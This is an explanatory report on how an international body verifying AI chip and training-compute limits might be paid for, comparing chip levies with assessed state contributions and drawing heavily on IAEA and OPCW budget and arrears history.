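# Paying for an International AI Verification Body: Chip Levies Compared with State Contributions

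## What an AI verification body would do, and how such bodies are paid

An AI verification body is an international organisation that checks whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) comply with it. Neither the body nor a treaty for it to verify exists yet. The agreements researchers have in mind would cap the number of AI chips a country makes or owns, the size of its computing clusters, or the computation a developer may use to train one model. AI chips are specialised processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), used in data centres to train and run large AI models. Most designs for the body borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

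An AI verification body could bill its member states every year, as the IAEA does. It could also be funded by a chip levy, a compulsory charge on AI chips with the proceeds reserved for the body. A levy is an option because AI chips are expensive goods with buyers and sellers who could pay it. Which arrangement would work better depends a good deal on what the inspectors would do.

### Why the proposals count chips

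Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of chips and a great deal of electricity, and an inspector can count chips and read a power meter. When the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and others suggested an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, critics objected that AI is intangible software, which inspectors can't weigh or seal as they do uranium. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) accepts that this may be true of a finished model but denies that it is true of training.

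Few companies make the hardware that a verification body would need to count. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate controls on nuclear exports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) names the main companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to fabricate those processors. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. China has its own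 supply chain, which Scher and colleagues call emerging, and a verification body would miss it without access to Chinese plants.

Larger data centres are also easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power) is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

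That gradient matters because the cluster size that inspectors need to watch may shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower their threshold by two-thirds every year, from 10,000 chips to about 370 after three years. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms as well, which is far more contentious to police. Belfield concedes that his case for the whole scheme would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many places, or if more computation stopped yielding better models.

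### The work itself

A verification body would start with a list of AI chips. In Belfield's proposal, each state-of-the-art chip would carry a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer from manufacture to disposal. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. Scher and colleagues would make states responsible for reporting. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each government would submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, chip type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect few hobbyists. Governments would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, and the body would count a broken chip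 as working until it had certified the chip's destruction.

Both designs include factory inspections, because a register is reliable only if someone checks what enters it. Scher and colleagues would have the body monitor memory and processor fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, then track each chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. A plant that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. They cite as precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stand at the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that came out. Belfield proposes only random audits along the supply chain. He reasons that a data centre able to train a leading model needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal any diversion.

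The two designs differ more on data-centre inspections. Belfield treats them as a distant goal and would confine them to the largest clusters, where inspectors would open randomly chosen racks and look for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. His concern is commercial secrecy. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors on site from the start. They suggest that every declared cluster should be within 12 hours' reach of an airport with scheduled international flights. They also add challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host country would have 24 hours to grant access, and no country could face more than 20 such visits a year.

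The last task, monitoring what the chips are doing, is the hardest and probably the most expensive. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one, and the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids only large-scale training, meaning any run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is slightly less than developers used for near-leading models in mid-2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. To tell training from ordinary use, the body could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, ask operators to declare their workloads, and rerun some of those workloads to check the declarations. Security features built into the chips might one day let the body do most of this remotely. Scher and colleagues expect those features to take another two to five years to develop.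 Until then, they would either keep inspectors on site continuously or have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains a continuous presence at each American commercial nuclear plant by stationing two resident inspectors there. An AI body staffed this way would have a payroll that grows with the number of data centres, whereas one that relied on remote checks would spend more on engineers and less on travel.

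### What the proposals provide for money

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set safety standards for leading models, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to the technology, a combination he copies from the IAEA's statute. The agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He sets out five phases for the agency and four for the agreement, but doesn't say in either account who would pay for the agency. The closest he comes is a passing mention of proposals from France's national AI commission, including a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism. The solidarity mechanism sounds like a levy, but its purpose was computing infrastructure in developing countries, not inspection.

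The omission is understandable in a paper about what institutions might do, but it matters because his agency would have to pay for more than inspections. Sharing the benefits of AI with poorer states could easily cost more than monitoring the rich ones. He also mentions a similar but cheaper body, an International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. It would mainly certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to inspect individual firms and facilities.

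Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address funding in one sentence of their proposal, a full treaty text with commentary. The institute is a research group that regards artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) as a probable cause of human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would oversee a Coalition Technical Body that keeps the register and coordinates inspections. Article III, paragraph 5 provides that council members fund the coalition's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the council decides.

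The two governments that would pay for the technical body would also have tight control over it, and they have the most to hide from it. They would appoint its director-general and could dismiss that person at will, and each could veto the body's decisions. The council adopts the budget by consensus, so either government could block an increase, and Article III has no fallback for a year in which they disagree. Other parties would owe nothing to the regular budget. The articles on registration, factories and chip use set no fee on chips, and the commentary on Article III explains the vetoes but not the funding rule.

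Scher and colleagues might reply that this is intentional. They want the central body to do only what must be done centrally, and they expect the United States and China to run parallel verification with their own intelligence services. The technical body must pass everything it learns to those services. Much of the cost of verification would then fall on national budgets and never appear in the coalition's accounts. If the technical body were underfunded, both superpowers could still do some verification themselves. Other coalition members would be in a weaker position, since a smaller state that wanted independent assurance would depend on an inspectorate it had no share in funding.

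### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Nothing governments have agreed so far would need a budget of this kind. In September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the key passages from both governments. Each describes a forum to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also covered. Neither passage mentions inspectors or limits on chips or training.

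On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

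Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026; Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Bessent's quoted words nor Xi's remarks, as relayed by the state news agency Xinhua, support this, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

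The US and Chinese governments disagree most about chips, which a verification body would have to count. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records objections from China's foreign and commerce ministries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the large unresolved disputes. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

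Membership in the agreement determines who can be billed. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely, which would mean a dozen or more wealthy contributors and no access to Chinese plants. The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that China would take part, and it has two contributors. A levy would depend less on which states joined, but only if the states that host the main chip firms were members.

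### Three kinds of income

An international organisation can be funded by assessed contributions, voluntary contributions, or its own revenue, and many combine them. An assessed contribution is a sum that each member state must pay every year, on a scale the members have agreed. A voluntary (or "extrabudgetary") contribution is extra money that a state or other donor chooses to give, often for a purpose the donor names. An organisation's own revenue, which would include a chip levy, comes from levies or fees on an activity it oversees or a service it provides.

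The choice between state contributions and a chip levy depends first on which provides steadier income. State contributions depend on finance ministries and legislatures releasing the money, and a large member in a dispute with the organisation can pay late or not at all. Income from a levy would rise and fall with chip sales, which the treaty itself could reduce. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let their Executive Council cap annual chip production. Under such a cap, a levy on new chips would raise less money, but inspectors would still have to monitor all the older chips.

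Funding can also affect inspectors' freedom to report what they find. A state that pays a large share of the budget can threaten to stop, and it may be the state under inspection. Levy money might reduce this leverage, but it might also lead to capture, in which an inspector comes to serve those it oversees or those who pay it. The risk of capture is a concern because so few companies make AI chips. This concentration makes the chips easy to count, but it also means that a levy would leave the body largely dependent on Nvidia's sales.

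How much both concerns matter depends on how much money the body needs. A small secretariat that keeps a register and audits a sample of racks could probably run on negligible contributions from states. Resident inspectors at every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would cost much more, and the cost would rise again each time better algorithms required a lower threshold.

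## Assessed contributions and how they pay for nuclear inspection

The IAEA pays for inspections mainly out of its regular budget, which its 180 member states fund through assessed contributions. The secretariat uses a formula to calculate each state's bill, and the General Conference, where every member has a seat, approves the result. An AI verification body could copy the formula almost unchanged. Collecting the money is harder, and in 2026 late payments left both the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons short of cash.

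### From the budget to a state's bill

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) splits the 2026 budget in two because members do not all pay for inspections in the same proportion. Of the €439.0 million total, €172.4 million is for safeguards, which covers nuclear verification, and €266.6 million is for everything else the Agency does, including work on reactor safety, medicine and farming. About $61 million of the total is due in dollars, which the secretariat adds to the euros at a notional rate of one to one.

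The secretariat then works out a percentage for each member, starting from the scale by which United Nations members share the UN's regular budget, which mostly follows national income. The United States, the largest payer, has a UN rate of 22 per cent but an IAEA rate of 25 per cent. The 21 states on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent keep that rate at the IAEA. Those 22 states account for 25.021 per cent of the total, which leaves 74.979 per cent for the other 158. Their UN rates add up to 77.944 per cent, so the secretariat multiplies each one by 74.979 ÷ 77.944, or 0.962, to get the state's base rate.

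For the non-safeguards part, a state owes its base rate times €266.6 million. For the safeguards part, the IAEA used to shield many members, most of them poorer, from some of the cost of inspections. Members agreed to phase out this relief, which has been shrinking since 2006. The secretariat still classes 122 states as "shielded" and sorts them into Categories 2, 3 and 4, but those in Categories 2 and 3 now pay their full base rate. States in Category 4 pay 88 per cent of theirs in 2026 and should reach 100 per cent in about 2032. Another 26 states, nearly all of them recent members, also pay the base rate. The remaining 32 states cover the rest in proportion to their base rates, so they pay somewhat more than the base rate for safeguards.

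A state with a UN rate of 0.1 per cent has a base rate of 0.1 × 0.962, or 0.0962 per cent. The table shows its 2026 bill, first if it pays the full base rate for safeguards and then if it belongs to Category 4.

| | Full safeguards share | 88 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-safeguards part (0.0962% of €266.6 million) | €256,400 | €256,400 |
| Safeguards part (0.0962% of €172.4 million) | €165,900 | €146,000 |
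| Total | €422,300 | €402,400 |

The relief saves the state about €19,900, a little under 5 per cent of its bill, and the 32 unshielded states pay that amount instead. The United States, at the top of the scale, owes at least €109.7 million, and a state on the minimum rate owes about €4,400.

A state's bill also depends on which other states are members. According to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026), the United States and China together pay 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so China's UN rate is about 20 per cent. If China left the IAEA and the budget stayed the same, the coefficient would rise from 0.962 to about 1.29, and the state in the example would owe roughly 35 per cent more. An AI verification body would have this problem from the start if, as Belfield thought more likely, it began as a group of American allies without China.

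### What assessment does well

Members do not have to negotiate their shares every year. A finance ministry can estimate what it will owe by multiplying its UN rate by the coefficient and the budget. The IAEA's assessed income would not change if reactor orders fell, whereas a levy on new chips would raise less whenever chip sales fell. The drawback is that a boom in reactor building brings the Agency no extra money unless its members agree to pay more.

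Every member pays something, so every member has a stake in the inspectorate. The 21 states on the minimum rate together contribute only about €92,000, but their participation helps the Agency's standing. If only the United States paid the inspectors, for example, Iran's government would find it easier to dismiss a report on its nuclear programme as American. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would lack this advantage, because only the United States and China would fund its technical body.

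Members also control what the Agency spends. The Board of Governors, a smaller group of member states, examines the accounts and the budget and makes recommendations to the General Conference (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*). The Comptroller and Auditor General of India is currently the external auditor. In May 2026 the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the IAEA, noted that staff costs were 74 per cent of the operational regular budget, just under the 75 per cent cap. It asked the Agency to spend the savings on technical cooperation, which helps poorer members use nuclear technology.

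That request points to a difficulty for inspectors, which is that members want different things from the Agency. Nuclear verification takes 39 per cent of the operational regular budget, and the Group of 77 insists that the budget reflect the "equal importance" of promoting nuclear technology, safety and safeguards. A large payer that wants more inspections may therefore have to offer more technical cooperation too. The agency Belfield proposes would be open to the same bargaining, because it would promote access to AI as well as police AI.

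### Zero real growth and zero nominal growth

The largest payers have long used their influence to hold spending down. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) traces the practice to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the major Western contributors. The group began consulting in the 1960s, when international organisations were rapidly gaining members and costs were rising with them. In the 1980s it started to impose "zero real growth" across the UN system, meaning that budgets could rise no faster than prices.

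The case for such a ceiling rests on the mismatch between votes and payments. The IAEA's Statute gives each member one vote and requires a two-thirds majority on budget questions, which is 120 of its 180 members. Many members pay a small fraction of one per cent of the budget. A new programme costing €10 million a year would cost a state on the minimum rate €100 and the United States €2.5 million, so states that pay very little could vote for programmes that a few rich countries would mostly finance. A growth ceiling protects the large payers without their having to win every such argument. In practice, IAEA members seek consensus on the budget, which already gives large payers a good deal of protection.

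A ceiling also pushes managers to find savings, which is the argument the United States makes most often at the UN. An American delegate praised the UN's 2026 budget, which abolished 2,900 posts, as "leaner and better prioritized", according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in Washington in August 2026 that the Geneva Group, which he described as the top ten contributors, privately agrees with much of what the United States says about the UN. The Russian state news agency TASS reported his remarks in *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. Grossi was campaigning to become UN secretary-general at the time, so he had reason to sound sympathetic to the largest donors.

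Carlson and Tilemann object that the Geneva Group applied the rule to every organisation, whatever its role. A conference secretariat can hold fewer meetings, but the IAEA has safeguards agreements that oblige it to inspect. It also took on demanding inspections in Iraq and Iran while its budget did not grow.

"Zero nominal growth" is harsher than zero real growth because it holds the budget at the same cash figure while inflation reduces its value. Carlson and Tilemann describe a drift across the UN system from zero real growth to zero nominal growth. The IAEA's latest change came after its 2025 budget. In the foreword to *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025*, Grossi wrote that it kept to zero real growth. The secretariat proposed zero real growth again for the next two years, but members refused.

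The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. This is slightly more than the sum of members' bills because the Agency has a little income of its own. Members removed a price adjustment of 3.8 per cent a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. Because the increases would have compounded, that works out at about €16.8 million in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027. If prices rise as the secretariat assumed, the 2027 budget will buy about 7 per cent less than the 2025 budget did.

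The cut also affects nuclear verification, which gets €171.4 million in 2026 and the same in 2027. If its budget had risen by 3.8 per cent a year, the 2027 figure would be about €184.7 million. Meanwhile, Grossi writes in the same document that the Agency applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities. He expects both to grow rapidly because governments have promised to triple nuclear power capacity in the coming decades. The secretariat did find savings, as supporters of a ceiling would hope, but they came to €4.4 million over the two years, less than a tenth of what members had cut.

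Members revisited the 2027 figures in 2026, and the draft left the regular budget frozen. In February the Group of 77's *G-77 and China statement* (2026) called this another reduction of 3.8 per cent and insisted that it set no precedent against the usual price adjustment. In May the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) described consecutive frozen budgets as real cuts that would not be sustainable, and added that safeguards would probably need more money as nuclear material and facilities increased. It still supported the draft "in the spirit of consensus". The General Conference, which has the final say, was to meet in September.

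The European Union and the Group of 77, whose members make up most of the IAEA, both thought the budget too small, but the freeze still went ahead at committee stage. Requiring consensus favours whoever wants to spend least. Scher and colleagues propose that their Executive Council, which would have just two members, also adopt its budget by consensus.

An AI verification body with a frozen budget would fall behind faster than the IAEA has. Reactors take years to build, and inspectors know where they are. As algorithms improved, AI inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters every year, so the number of sites would grow while inflation reduced what the budget could buy. Assessed contributions do not require a frozen budget. A treaty could link the budget to the number of registered clusters, though governments that dislike open-ended bills would probably resist that.

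### Late payment and its one sanction

Under the Agency's financial regulations, a contribution is due in full on 1 January or 30 days after the state receives the Director General's request, whichever is later. The secretariat also urges members to tell it by 1 January when they intend to pay so that it can forecast its cash, which suggests that it expects some to pay late.

A member more than two years in arrears loses its vote in the Agency's governing bodies. Carlson and Tilemann describe this as the only sanction, and they think it has been enough to deter prolonged default. It is a weak deterrent to late payment, though, especially by a large contributor. A state that pays nine months late every year keeps its vote. The United States could fall almost two years behind, owing close to €220 million, or half of all members' assessments for one year, and still vote on the budget.

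Late payments had already caused a cash shortage in 2023, which members relieved in 2024, but a worse one followed. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), a May 2026 comment on the 2025 accounts, put outstanding regular-budget contributions at €124.2 million and called the increase unprecedented. It described the sum as nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, although it is closer to 28 per cent of that year's €442.1 million budget, or more than three months' spending. The Agency had little room to absorb the shortfall because it had used 99.8 per cent of its 2025 regular budget.

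In June 2026 Grossi told the Board of Governors that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) repeats his warning and adds that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year. Carlson and Tilemann report that Grossi also warned that month that the Agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. When they wrote in September, the Agency was still inspecting Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant, but they described the crisis as continuing.

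Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which have both increasingly failed to pay on time. They write that the two countries account for 45 per cent of the annual budget, "roughly USD 250 million". The $250 million appears to be the two countries' share, although the wording is ambiguous and a summary that The Korea Times (2026) set above the article gives it as the whole budget. At the exchange rate Reuters used in November 2026, when it valued €83 million at $91 million, the IAEA's assessments for 2026 come to about $475 million. Forty-five per cent of that is about $214 million, somewhat below Carlson and Tilemann's figure. The percentage looks sound, since the American base rate is 25 per cent and the Chinese rate, on the same formula, is about 19.

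Both countries were also behind on their UN contributions. Unpaid contributions to the UN grew from $760 million at the end of 2024 to $1.59 billion on 1 December 2025, according to IISD. At the start of July 2026, the UN's controller said that the money would run out at the end of August, as Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026) reported. The United States then owed about $2 billion, having paid a small fraction of what was due, and China owed about $430 million. The controller added that China usually pays in instalments, so its debt may partly reflect the timing of its payments.

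The two governments' reasons for delaying payment matter for an inspectorate. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays bullying and think they could distort the IAEA's programmes and priorities, but give no example of the Agency changing an inspection or a finding because of a delay. Grossi has suggested a motive for the United States, though he was talking about the UN, not the IAEA. He said it was not illogical for a country that pays 22 to 25 per cent of the costs to hold money back when it dislikes the institution's direction. He also called assessed contributions an obligation that states should meet.

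Washington still seems to see value in inspection. In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) noted that the State Department had identified two leading nonproliferation agencies as serving American security and economic interests. The reported funding limits still applied to both. An AI verification body could therefore have its largest member's approval and still not receive that member's money.

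When some members default, the cost falls on those that pay promptly. Carlson and Tilemann name Japan, South Korea and Australia. These countries cannot easily make up the shortfall, because the formula does not raise their assessments when another member defaults. The usual workaround is voluntary contributions, which pose some risk to the Agency's neutrality.

### How large a reserve would help

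To deal with late payment, the secretariat has proposed in an informal paper to members that they enlarge the working capital fund, a reserve that lets the Agency pay its staff and suppliers until contributions arrive. The Group of 77 said in February 2026 that it was ready to discuss the paper. In May the European Union supported raising the fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, with the details to be settled in 2027. One-twelfth of the €442.1 million budget is about €36.8 million, or one month's spending.

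A fund holding one month's spending would be small compared with recent shortfalls. The €124.2 million outstanding from the 2025 accounts is more than three times the size of such a fund, and the American contribution alone equals about three months' spending. The secretariat bills members for advances to the fund on the same terms as contributions, so part of the reserve would have to come from the states that pay late.

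The UN's rules used to require it to return unspent money to members. Secretary-General António Guterres blamed this requirement for worsening the UN's cash shortage. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, Bloomberg reported. The change only helps an organisation that underspends, and the IAEA spends nearly everything it is due.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows how quickly a reserve can run out. The OPCW carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has 193 member states and, like the IAEA, depends on assessed contributions. On 23 November 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributed this largely to missing American payments.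 Dallafior did not name the United States, but she told staff that the largest payer had not yet paid its 2026 contribution in full.

Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid share, about €13.6 million, was roughly two-thirds of the €20 million gap that Dallafior gave in her speech, reported in TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve.

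Dallafior asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while the organisation revised its plans for 2027. The pause included deployments to Syria. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the Syrian authorities had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons there and were preparing to destroy them. This work stopped too, although donors had paid for part of it with voluntary contributions. A month earlier, Koblentz had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

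The OPCW had a reserve of €8 million on a budget of €83 million. That is more than the one-twelfth of the budget that the IAEA's secretariat wants to hold, which for the OPCW would be €6.9 million. The reserve still ran out before the end of the year, largely because one member responsible for a fifth of the budget had not paid in full. To get through a whole year without American or Chinese contributions, the IAEA would need about €198 million in reserve, more than five months' spending. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would have only those two contributors. If they split the cost evenly, it would need six months' spending in reserve to get through a year in which either paid nothing.

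## Voluntary contributions and what they buy

When the regular budget cannot cover everything IAEA members want, the Agency asks some of them for extrabudgetary contributions, which donors often earmark for a purpose they choose. The IAEA's 2026–2027 budget lists €159.4 million of operating work and €28.2 million of capital spending for 2026 that the regular budget does not cover. Together they equal 42 per cent of the regular budget. The Agency labels this work "unfunded", so these are amounts it hopes to receive, not amounts donors have given.

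Nuclear verification accounts for €51.3 million of the request, with €40.2 million for operations and €11.1 million for capital. The regular budget provides €172.4 million for verification, so the Agency is seeking about €3 from donors for every €10 it gets from assessments. Nuclear security, which helps states protect nuclear material, depends far more on donors. It gets €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43.0 million.

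### What the money pays for

The table compares the regular budget for each kind of verification work in 2026 with the amount the Agency is seeking from donors, in millions of euros.

| Work | Regular budget | Sought from donors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and evaluations of states | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| Instruments | 25.0 | 8.7 |
| Computing and security | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Planning and training | 9.5 | 7.0 |
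| Information analysis | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Monitoring the 2015 Iran deal | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Readiness to return to North Korea | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Management, shared services and special projects | 19.9 | 1.6 |
| Major capital investment | 1.0 | 11.1 |

Inspections barely depend on donors, but donors would pay about a quarter of the planned cost of instruments, 30 per cent of that of computing, and more than 90 per cent of that of major capital investment. They would also pay two-thirds of the cost of monitoring the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

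According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), 23 countries and the European Commission run support programmes for safeguards. Some give cash and others give goods or services. Two Australian laboratories analyse the environmental samples that inspectors collect, for example, and Germany trains inspectors to work at uranium enrichment plants. Safeguards received $27.4 million in cash in 2022, which helped pay for 35 outside experts and 24 junior officers. Nobody knows the total value of the goods and services because the Agency does not track it.

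The 2026 request is worth about $56 million, twice the cash safeguards received in 2022. Unless donors supply much of the difference in kind, some of the listed work will probably not happen.

Donors contribute voluntarily but are not entirely free to choose their projects. The safeguards department publishes its priorities every two years, then sends specific requests to the donors it thinks have the interest and resources to help. In 2022, GAO counted 410 such requests in progress, of which the United States had taken on 105 and China three.

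### Why donors cannot hire more inspectors

IAEA officials told GAO that the Agency pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from its regular budget, because voluntary contributions aren't guaranteed and it can't rely on them for core work. Donors therefore can't threaten to stop paying inspectors' salaries, but the Agency can employ only as many inspectors as assessed contributions will cover. Voluntary contributions could still buy equipment for those inspectors, such as better radiation detectors.

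A frozen budget tightens this limit. The Agency's staff cost €324.1 million in 2026, and the Director General's cap of 75 per cent of the operational regular budget is €327.1 million, which leaves €3.0 million for extra staff across all departments. If pay rose by 3.8 per cent, the rate the secretariat had assumed for prices, the existing staff would cost €12.3 million more. The Agency would then have to either employ fewer people or raise the cap and cut other spending.

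The Iran deal shows that there can be exceptions to the salary rule in an emergency. GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) reported that monitoring would cost about $10 million a year for 15 years and that donors would pay all of it through 2016. The total apparently included inspectors, since the Agency planned to move inspector costs into the regular budget afterwards. For 2017 to 2019, it planned to move €5.2 million of the annual €9.2 million cost into that budget, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2016) reports that voluntary money has also supported additional inspections in Iran and North Korea.

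But money didn't solve the staffing problem, because inspectors take time to recruit and train. The Agency therefore planned to transfer 18 experienced inspectors to Iran from other divisions. GAO noted that this could leave other countries understaffed, a risk the Agency hoped to reduce with remote monitoring and donated experts. An AI verification body would probably face the same shortage if a new agreement suddenly doubled the number of data centres it had to visit.

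Funding for the Iran mandate was also uncertain from the start. In August 2015 the Board of Governors authorised the monitoring for the full length of Iran's commitments, but "subject to the availability of funds". An AI treaty could contain the same clause, which would let governments claim to have agreed on verification without having paid for it.

Inspections in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are another partial exception. These states may keep nuclear weapons, so they open only selected facilities to inspectors. The regular budget has about €1.5 million for this work in 2026, and the IAEA is seeking another €1.4 million from donors. One of its three regional inspection divisions gets no regular-budget money for it. In 2022, the United States gave the Agency $0.75 million to cover the expenses of inspecting American government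 sites.

That does little harm in the nuclear case because nobody relies on these visits to find out whether the United States has a bomb. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would be the countries everyone else most wanted inspected. If they paid voluntarily for inspections on their own territory, each could end them by not renewing its contribution.

The salary rule would also affect the choice between resident inspectors and remote checks. The cost of resident inspectors is mostly salaries, which donors could not cover. Remote checks need sensors, software and laboratory research, which donors already pay for at the IAEA. A short-staffed AI body would therefore be tempted to rely on remote checks before they were ready. Development can be slow even with generous support. The IAEA proposed an automatic system for verifying uranium cylinders in 2007 and received a prototype from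 an American laboratory in February 2022, according to GAO.

### What donors can influence

Most of the voluntary money comes from the United States. In 2022 it gave 76 per cent of the Agency's voluntary cash contributions ($89.8 million of $118.5 million) and 64 per cent of those for safeguards ($17.6 million of $27.4 million), compared with about 25 per cent of assessed contributions.

This dependence is old, and American policy contributed to it. In 1998, GAO found that the United States had paid almost 40 per cent of the 1997 safeguards budget once voluntary contributions were included. It recommended that the State Department reconsider its support for zero real growth, so that the IAEA would rely less on American donations. The department did so, but the government decided not to exempt the IAEA from its limits on budget growth. The largest donor therefore helped to keep the regular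 budget small, which made its donations more necessary. Whether or not the United States was seeking influence, this moved spending from a budget that all members approve to one that Washington could adjust by itself.

*The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, a study of UN financing, notes that earlier research found wealthy donors using voluntary funding to hold down costs and constrain organisations. Poorer members can also increase dependence on voluntary funding. According to HSToday's *GAO Finds Funding Resources Concerns at International Nuclear Agency*, states that do not support the IAEA's nuclear security role resist a larger regular budget for it. Supporters then pay voluntarily, often for projects they select. The State Department described voluntary contributions as "voluntary, unpredictable, and often comes with conditions" in a reply quoted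 in the Arms Control Association's *GAO Studies IAEA Nuclear Security Funds*.

Carlson and Tilemann worry that filling budget gaps this way could compromise the IAEA's neutrality. The theoretical case for their concern is strong. In *Money and multilateralism*, the political scientist Erin Graham (2015) argues that different funding rules amount to different ways of governing an organisation, and that mandatory contributions, unlike voluntary ones, fit the traditional idea of members deciding together. In *Funding Global Governance*, the lawyer Kristina Daugirdas (2021) explains that the governing body loses control of priorities when earmarked gifts become a large part of the budget. In the extreme case, the organisation's programme would be the sum of the activities that individual donors chose to fund.

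Donors' influence over priorities is fairly easy to see. Some have tried to stop the World Health Organization (WHO) from spending their gifts in countries under their sanctions, and others have required it to hire their own nationals. It is harder to show that donors change what an organisation reports about its members, which would matter most to an AI inspectorate.

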